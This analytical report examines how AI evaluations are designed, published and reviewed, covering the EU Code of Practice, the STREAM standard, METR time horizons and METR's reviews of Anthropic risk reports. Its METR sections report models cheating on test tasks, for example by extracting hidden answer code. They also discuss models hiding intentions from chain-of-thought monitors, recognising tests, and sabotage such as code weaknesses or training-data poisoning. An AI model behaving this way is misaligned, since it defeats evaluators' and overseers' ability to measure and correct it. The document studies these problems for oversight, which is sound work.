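The European Union's AI Act required more detailed rules for general-purpose AI models than the Act itself contains. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. The office issued an open call for participants, and nearly 1,000 joined the opening meeting in September 2024. They included companies, academics, civil society organisations and copyright holders, so the process mainly consulted organised interests.

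Independent experts chaired four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered how to assess severe risks, how to reduce them technically and how companies should govern them. Participants commented in writing and in meetings on drafts published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final Code appeared in July 2025, about two months late. The chairs explained their main changes from draft to draft but were not required to answer each participant. Outsiders can seldom trace a change to a particular comment.

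Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that large AI companies had better access to the drafting of the Code. Model providers attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to compete for attention in large online meetings. The Commission had already explained publicly that it held the workshops because the Code was mainly addressed to providers, and had promised to share minutes with all participants. The AI Act supports this distinction, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and academia "may support the process".

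This reply justifies consulting providers separately about what is feasible. It is less convincing for questions such as which harms a company must assess, because providers have an obvious interest in the answer and no special knowledge of what the public will tolerate. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final Code specifies four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It leaves risks to fundamental rights to a more open-ended identification process. The change fits the critics' account, but lobbying may not have caused it, because the chairs also had to follow the Act's narrow definition of systemic risk.

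The companies had another source of influence because the Code works only if they sign it. Meta refused to sign. A civil society group could also reject the text, but that would not have kept any model outside the Code.

### Can the public judge technical risk?

Critics of public involvement argue that people without training cannot judge technical risk, and for many questions they are right. Users who rated advice about technology-facilitated abuse, as described earlier, did not reliably distinguish sound answers from flawed ones. Field testers in ARIA may also have missed errors. Their answers gave the travel adviser a risk score of 1.67, while the annotators' labels gave it 3.06. A tester who has never visited a city may not notice an invented landmark there. The two scores come from different questions, however, so missed errors may explain only part of the gap.

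A lack of technical expertise rules people out of fewer evaluation tasks than critics of public involvement suggest. A red teamer can show that a model leaks protected data without understanding why it does, and anyone can check the result. A citizen can say how many delayed products she would accept to avoid one epidemic without knowing virology, but she needs to know what would be lost through the delay and what an epidemic might do. Whoever writes her briefing on these effects can influence her answer, so experts who disagree should write it together or each write their own part.

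### Participation without power

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) raise a more serious objection in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a system look legitimate while keeping every important decision for itself. They point out that much participation is work, such as labelling data, and that much consultation is brief and leaves no lasting relationship. In their view, participation that serves justice would need long-term partnerships in which communities share power and benefits.

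Public red teaming is open to this criticism. Participants produce data that developers and agencies can use, often in return for prizes or the experience, but they don't decide how it is used. Kim's participants felt more empowered after testing but gained no say over the models. At the National Academies workshop, Kenneth Holstein said that community members and front-line workers who take part in AI evaluation can rarely shape the measures.

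Despite this objection, the findings can still be useful. If an unpaid volunteer discovers a leak, for example, the developer can fix it. But the organiser can't present the volunteer's work as public consent to the release. A participatory exercise gives people some power if the organisers state in advance which decision it can change, who will make that decision and by when that person must reply. Organisers should also pay participants and let them publish a separate statement if they disagree with the official account.

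### Which design choices suit public input

The public can contribute most to choices about values and everyday experience. Affected groups should help choose which harms, languages and situations to test, because designers are likely to overlook harms they have never faced. They should also help define harms that depend on how people experience them, such as a demeaning reply. A broader sample of citizens is better placed to weigh the risk of needless safeguards against the risk of an unsafe release, because the affected groups on either side have strong reasons to give their own losses more weight.

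Some technical questions are poor subjects for a public vote because the quality of an answer does not depend on how many people support it. These include questions about statistical methods, sample sizes, probability estimates, techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and whether a proxy task predicts success at the real one. Outsiders with the right skills should still be able to challenge such choices in writing, including through comment periods on technical guidance.

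Some tests also have to be closed to the public. Organisers cannot ask the public to find out which instructions would help a novice make a biological weapon, because anyone who succeeded would have those instructions. Citizens could still decide how to weigh the risk of an outbreak against the loss of research, and specialists could then work out which test result corresponds to that judgment.

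## Publishing design choices so that outsiders can challenge them

Outsiders can object to a proxy task, a scoring rule or a statistical method only if they know that an evaluation uses it. Hanna Wallach told the National Academies workshop that any measurement involves many assumptions and decisions, and that nobody can interpret the result without considering them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the lack of transparency about how evaluators carry out their measurements is a recurring problem.

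Evaluators can make their choices easier to challenge by following a reporting standard, registering their analysis plan before they see any results, asking for comments on a draft, or publishing enough data for others to recompute the result under different assumptions.

### What a record of design choices contains

For each important design choice, the designer should record the option chosen, the alternatives, the reason, the likely effect on the result and who decided. The table shows part of an invented record for a trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with or without a model's help.

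| Option taken | Alternative | Reason | Likely effect on measured uplift | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison group uses a search engine | It uses last year's model | The threat model starts from a novice without AI | Raises it | Evaluation designer |
| A nearly correct result counts as a failure | It earns half credit | A nearly correct procedure produces no agent | Unknown | Five laboratory instructors, by four votes to one |
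| Novices have five days | They have four weeks | Laboratory time is expensive | Lowers it, if help matters most after a first failure | Developer's budget holder |

Readers can use the fourth column to see whether the choices lean in one direction. Six choices that each lower an estimate by 10% together lower it by 47%, even if each is defensible. The last column shows a critic what kind of argument might work. The instructors might reconsider partial credit if someone showed them that beginners can often rescue a nearly correct result. The budget holder has made no scientific claim, so a critic would have to argue that a longer trial is worth the money.

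The designer should record each choice and the reasons for it when making the choice, because reasons written after the results tend to fit the results. An evaluation involves hundreds of small decisions, and a complete list would be unreadable, so the record can focus on choices that might move the result across the threshold.

### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

Developers usually publish their safety tests in a model report, also known as a system card, when they release a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposed a standard for what these reports should disclose about benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

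The three lead authors began with a checklist that one member of the team had written for analysing such reports. Each expanded it separately, and they merged their drafts. They then took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies, chosen for their experience with transparency standards, evaluation design or chemical and biological misuse. Five people used a near-final version to score two real model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response.

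The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Number of criteria | Example of what a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | How graders settled their disagreements |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Confidence intervals and the number of runs |
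| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were and how long they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Some criteria apply only to certain tests, such as those with human graders. A developer gets half a point for reporting a stated minimum of information and a full point for also reporting all or most of the rest. The information must appear in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline published only in the benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

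STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full marks by accurately describing a badly designed evaluation, though readers would then be able to see what was wrong with it. The standard covers a developer's choices better than it covers who made them, although developers are also asked to describe notable internal disagreements about the results. The STREAM team removed or adapted criteria that the people they consulted had flagged as sensitive, and tried to limit the extra work for safety teams. This makes developers more likely to adopt the standard, but STREAM therefore partly reflects what developers were willing to disclose.

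Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three reports from spring 2025. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 did so for 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro for 5 of 19. Between them, the three companies at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each could improve by copying the others. None met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion.

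The choice of answer format can hide a change in capability. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had published its report before SecureBio recommended the harder format, and it had disclosed which format it used, but it had not explained that the easier format might not distinguish the two models.

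Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The added scores make Gemini's results look like roughly expert performance rather than a modest improvement. Their comparison is also flawed, as they disclose, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

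All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. To limit this problem, two of them scored most tests separately before the group discussed their differences, and they sent their judgments to the companies for comment. The three reports came out before the standard did, so the scores are a starting point for later comparisons and can't show whether STREAM has changed what developers publish.

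### Registering the analysis before the results

Preregistration means committing to an analysis, and to an interpretation of each possible result, before seeing the data. It prevents a designer from trying several defensible analyses and reporting the most convenient one. Suppose a model is dangerous and any single analysis has a 10% chance of missing this. The designer runs five analyses and publishes the most reassuring one. If the analyses' errors are independent, the chance of wrongly reporting that the model is safe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Analyses of the same data usually make similar errors, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 10%.

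Under the STREAM standard, a developer must say what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered this in advance. It can register publicly or with a credible third party, so sensitive thresholds can stay confidential. In an example written for the standard, an imaginary developer tells the British and American government institutes that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices.

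The invented trial described earlier, which measured an uplift of 8 points with an interval from −9 to 25, shows why such a commitment matters. The model would not meet the 30-point condition. It would, however, fail a stricter rule that required the developer to rule out any uplift above 10 points. Both rules are defensible, but a developer that chooses between them after seeing the data already knows which one lets it release the model.

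Two of the developers that Reed and colleagues studied already do part of this. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic publishes a threshold for each benchmark but doesn't state how the results combine into a conclusion. Reed and colleagues recommend that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, without binding themselves to it. This flexibility seems reasonable because tests in this field often fail in unexpected ways. McCaslin and colleagues also let developers change a registered interpretation if they disclose the change.

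Registering a rule in advance shows that the designer didn't fit it to the results, but the rule may still be bad. Outsiders can object before testing starts only if the designer publishes the rule or asks for their views.

### Asking for comments on a draft

Comment periods suit methods that evaluators will use many times. On 30 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published voluntary draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. CAISI accepted comments until 31 March. It asked which practices were missing, which were well established and which were only emerging, and when other kinds of evaluation would be more useful.

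EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, joined 17 other civil society groups in a response led by the National Fair Housing Alliance. They asked NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement and to encourage benchmarks for particular fields, including housing and lending. In the Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the groups also praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, submitted findings they considered relevant to the draft.

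These responses need different kinds of answer. CAISI can judge a claim about agents' reliability by examining the research. The coalition's request is partly about which harms deserve priority. No experiment can settle that, so the most useful reply would be for CAISI to state its decision and explain the reasons.

NIST said that CAISI did not plan to publish the comments but warned that they might be subject to public disclosure. Outsiders can read the coalition's and Princeton's comments because the writers posted them. But outsiders have no routine way to find out what the comments as a whole changed, or why CAISI rejected a particular proposal. An agency could easily fix this by publishing each substantive objection alongside the agency's response. NIST continues to use comment periods. It released NIST AI 200-2, a framework for organisations that design their own evaluations, and took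 comments on it until 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

A 60-day comment period is too long for most pre-release tests of a single model. Developers could instead ask for comments on their standard methods between releases.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, publishes a closely studied measure of AI capability called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the analysis code, the raw data and a dated list of changes.

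METR gives each model several attempts at each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated *h* at about 12 hours in March 2026, and its results imply a *β* of about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts about 81% success on one-hour tasks and about 40% on 24-hour tasks.

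The 80% time horizon is the length of task a model completes four times in five. It equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the better-known 50% horizon. For the same model, it is only about 1 hour 10 minutes. A reader who wants to know when an AI system becomes reliable could reasonably prefer the 80% figure.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

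| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

In an invented example, a model attempts a long task eight times. Without cheating, it succeeds twice and fails twice. It cheats in the other four attempts. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 75% if cheating counts as success. When this happens on many of the longest tasks, the scoring choice shifts the fitted curve a lot.

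METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense for someone who wants to know how much useful work a model does, since an answer obtained by cheating is useless to an employer. But the rule will underestimate the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as successes mostly measures skill at breaking tests, though that skill would matter in an evaluation of hacking.

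METR already had its rule when it tested the model, so nobody can accuse it of choosing the 11.3-hour figure to suit OpenAI. It still doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It also suspects that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, so a full record of this design choice would include both.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Readers can use the published figures to debate how to treat cheating, but they can check the conclusion only as far as those other scores are public.

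### Recomputing the result under other assumptions

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The penalty had tended to raise the figures for strong models and lower those for weak ones, which made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

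METR then recalculated its results under other assumptions. The table shows how the 12-hour figure changed for Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to these assumptions because it was closest to the limit of the test.

| Change to the method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Assume success on every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | As low as about 8 hours |
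| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes lowers its score because the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds a penalty of −ln(0.001), or 6.9, compared with 3.9 when the prediction was 98%. A few careless failures on trivial tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve. Because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to anchor the other end, the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which gives the model a higher score.

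The adjustment for task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To correct for this, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that trend backwards to zero error. METR cannot rule out a true reduction in the horizon of anywhere from zero to 60%.

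METR notes that reasonable choices generally keep the results within its confidence intervals, which often range from half the estimate to double it. It considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But almost every alternative it tried lowered the 50% figure for recent models, which the interval alone doesn't show. Publishing the recalculations also lets critics see which assumption to challenge.

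In its report AI 800-3, NIST makes a similar case for stating statistical assumptions. It used 22 language models and three popular benchmarks to show how an explicit statistical model can also estimate how hard each question is and where the variation in scores comes from.

### What METR's critics could check

Because METR had published details of its tasks, outsiders could find weaknesses that were not visible in its headline figures. In *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a critic counted 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. If each task is scored as a pass or a fail, one more success raises a model's success rate on those 14 tasks by about 7 percentage points, and a true success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 26 points either way. The critic argued against drawing large conclusions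 about AI progress from so few tasks.

One reader agreed that the measurements were noisy and easy to game, but replied that the overall conclusion of exponential progress was hard to attack. This is somewhat persuasive, because a trend over several years draws on many models and tasks, even though a small sample makes a comparison between two similar models unreliable.

METR's staff have made some of the same criticisms. In January 2026, one of the original study's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of time horizons (METR, 2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced the upper end of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR also disclosed that it had measured human completion times for only five of the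 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest.

In another LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside critic tested the statistics by reanalysing the public data. A statistician who does some work with METR replied that the critic's method for calculating 80% time horizons was correct. The statistician had used the same approach in a separate model. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a single data point per task, as in the published data, was too little to learn much from, so an analysis that allowed for more uncertainty would depend heavily on its starting assumptions.

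### What has to stay secret

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some material. A test question about biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a detailed account of elicitation may help attackers or reveal commercial methods. Publishing even harmless questions can spoil a test, because they may end up in a model's training data and raise its score without making it more capable.

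Publishing evaluation tasks lets outsiders examine them, but it also lets developers train on them. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five in a group of AI research problems named RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on this group that leaving out the public tasks lowered its time horizon by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. METR suspects that the model is good at this kind of work and that a few tasks can have a large effect. Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's answer. Even publishing a list of topics carries some risk, because a developer could train on similar problems, perhaps inadvertently, as *How to game the METR plot* points out.

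Evaluators can keep some questions private and use them to check scores on the rest. SecureBio regularly tests models on a private set of tasks and compares the results with their scores on the tasks it shares. A model that does much better on the shared set may have seen those questions in training. In July 2026, NIST announced an evaluation programme that keeps all its test data from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will begin with models that process images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video.

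Evaluators who must remove material from a published report can say what kind of material it was and whether it affects the conclusion. SecureBio says whether the removed material affects the conclusion, and it does not let developers remove results because they are unfavourable. McCaslin and colleagues suggest publishing one test question with the pathogen's name and the crucial steps blacked out, which still shows readers how hard the task is. A developer that withholds more can show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement about them in the model report.

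How useful such a statement is depends on the access evaluators have to the model. The EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can use the model but not see inside it, and they receive minimal information. The middle level offers partial access to the model's workings and substantial information, and the highest offers full access and comprehensive information. The paper treats time as a separate aspect of access, since a few days may be too short to make good use of even full access.

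If reviewers state their level of access, readers can judge how much weight to give a favourable opinion. Readers also need to know who controlled publication. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, though OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions.

A developer can publish most of its record of design choices without revealing any test questions. For example, it can disclose that it gave no partial credit, that this probably lowered the score, and that its own staff made the decision.

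## Outside review of a developer's risk estimate

A developer always keeps some of the evidence behind its risk estimates private. In an external review, people outside the company examine that evidence and report whether it supports the estimate. METR did this three times for Anthropic between October 2025 and May 2026. In the third review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

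### Anthropic's argument about automated research

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report included a section on AI systems that automate research and development (R&D). A model that could do researchers' work unaided might speed up weapons research, or speed up AI research so much that safeguards fall behind. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Claude Opus 4.6, or from any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. As METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains, the argument has roughly three steps:

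1. Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It was therefore not close to fully automating AI research, which Anthropic treats as an early proxy for research in other fields.
3. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low.

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic therefore based the first step mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

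### How METR graded the claims

METR graded the report's major claims on three dimensions. Adequacy of information is whether the developer presented its evidence clearly and left no gaps it could easily have filled. Analytical rigor is whether the reasoning supports the claim with the right degree of confidence. Agreement is METR's own view of the claim, for which it may draw on evidence from outside the report.

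METR also sorted its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue probably does affect it. These are the grades in the updated version of the review:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | METR's agreement |
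|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
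| If Anthropic becomes less confident of the model's limits, its reports must cover more | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR found no critical issues, but this does not mean it approved of the argument. An issue counts as critical only if it threatens a conclusion, and METR had other reasons to accept this one. METR acknowledges that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. Reviewers could therefore grade the same flaw more harshly in a report on a model that outsiders knew less about. They could avoid this by grading the argument on its own evidence first, then adding their overall view.

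METR is uncertain about the second claim because Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, and METR did not investigate this deeply because it lacks expertise in fields such as biological weapons. METR still thinks AI research is likely to be automated first.

The other gap is that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. In a hypothetical example, researchers spend 90% of their time running experiments and 10% deciding which ones to run. If AI made running the experiments nearly instantaneous, the researchers would work about ten times as fast while still choosing every experiment themselves.

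### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five people initially chose higher answers, with three saying it was likely and two that it was already possible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined a different report that relied on the same survey. Anthropic then contacted those five.

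| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 11 | 15 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR classed this as a significant issue with the adequacy of information.

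One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the risk estimate, but the error is instructive because outsiders could not have found it without access to Anthropic's correspondence. METR missed it at first, writing in its March review that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones.

The follow-up is a bigger problem for the survey because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. Asking whether they had misunderstood a technical question was sensible, but some of the other 11 might also have misread it, by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic meant. The follow-up could therefore lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. METR adds that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, though it saw only summaries of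 the exchanges.

Even 16 clear answers of "under 50%" would not have settled the main question, because someone who put the chance at 49% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. METR recommends adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people enter any percentage, as organisers of expert elicitation usually do.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger protections, and its first line told employees that their answers would help rule that level out or in. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". After running randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers, METR already doubted that people judge such effects accurately.

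METR called the sample size a minor issue, which seems right. If the 16 were a random sample of staff, the five initial answers would be consistent with 11% to 59% of staff seeing the threshold as met or likely to be met. A larger sample would narrow that range, but even if 200 people had answered the same question, Anthropic would not have known whether they meant 49% or 0.1%.

### Why METR accepted the conclusion

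METR agreed that the risk was very low mainly because of evidence outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this kind of research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared benchmark results, an analysis of how its staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material meaningful but not sufficient.

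A reviewer can doubt the survey and still accept the conclusion, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the model can automate dangerous research, and thinks the survey result is three times as likely if it can't. The survey then lowers the probability to 3.6%, which is not very low for a catastrophe. Suppose also that months of uneventful public use are 20 times as likely if the model can't automate such research. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they lower the probability to about 0.2%, and public use is the stronger evidence.

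This is a reasonable way to estimate the risk from a model that is already public, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release a new one. It is also less reassuring about use inside a company, where staff may use a model in ways that outsiders never see. The method doesn't carry over to stronger models either. METR notes that neither Anthropic's report nor its own review applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

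### From first draft to publication

The review began on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement to the report. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April, and two finished versions on 27 April. It published both versions on 8 May.

The original version of METR's review assesses the report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumes that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" where the report described the improvements to the model's software. METR therefore dropped one significant and one minor issue, leaving no complaint in the updated version about how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR (2026) sensibly recommends the original, and promised another review if the published changes materially affected its opinion.

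Sharing a draft of the assessment lets the developer correct misunderstandings before publication and gives it a reason to fix its own mistakes. But if the reviewer publishes only the final assessment, the developer's first attempt looks better than it was. The reviewer can avoid this by publishing both the draft and the final assessment, with a list of the differences.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. METR describes this as a feature of a pilot process and wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic made no redactions in this case. It had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which discouraged a veto because people would have noticed if no review appeared. But a reviewer who knows a veto is possible may still write more cautiously, and outsiders can't tell whether that happened.

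Parts of Anthropic's approach are defensible. Its employees knew what a junior researcher's work involves, and the older tests no longer revealed the model's limits. It also acknowledged that it expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous. Its fullest response to METR concerns the earlier pilot. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) largely agreed with METR and with a second, internal review, but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements.

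### What changed between the three reviews

The two earlier reviews concerned sabotage, meaning actions an AI system takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, the system might insert a hidden weakness into code or poison its successor's training data.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | R&D automated by Opus 4.6 |
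| METR's view of the evidence | Enough to support the conclusion | Several weak subclaims | Inadequate |
| Fall in significant issues after revision | From 6 to 3 | By 2 | By 1 |
| Fall in minor issues after revision | From 17 to 9 | By 6 | By 1 |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Check for confidential information | General veto | General veto |
| Changes Anthropic's check led to | None | One issue reworded | None |

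METR agreed with Anthropic's estimate in all three reviews, but it relied more on outside evidence in 2026. In March it wrote that its confidence came partly from Opus 4.6 having already been public for weeks without a major incident. The May review covered a different danger, so the three are not fully comparable. Still, a developer's case gets harder to make as its models improve, because the developer can no longer point to simple tasks they fail.

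The pilot provides the best evidence that reviewers can uncover new facts. METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or reject. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but learn not to write them down, and anyone monitoring its reasoning would miss them.

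Anthropic first replied that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked for details, and the company investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report. Bowman and colleagues add that working with both review teams supported changes to training meant to make models' reasoning easier to monitor.

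METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's official answers with what employees believed. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR interviewed only one employee before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence that the answers were accurate, but the method is good because the employee had not seen Anthropic's answers.

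Private evidence can also make a reviewer less confident. For the March review, Anthropic told METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

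METR's main objection in March was that Anthropic's tests might miss bad behaviour because models can recognise when they are being tested. METR had also seen Opus 4.6 misbehave in ways the tests had not caught. While measuring time horizons, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor. But it had used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models, so the comparison is rough. METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk estimate but was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment.

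### Judging what a developer removes

For both sabotage reviews, METR saw the full report and judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of material the developer removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether the public reasons for removing it are right.
- Balance: whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
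- Materiality: whether the removed material bears on any of the reviewer's substantive disagreements.

In March, Anthropic removed five passages. It cited intellectual property for four, but one of those contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR thought some information from one passage could have been published with little downside, but that none of the five would have improved the public's understanding much.

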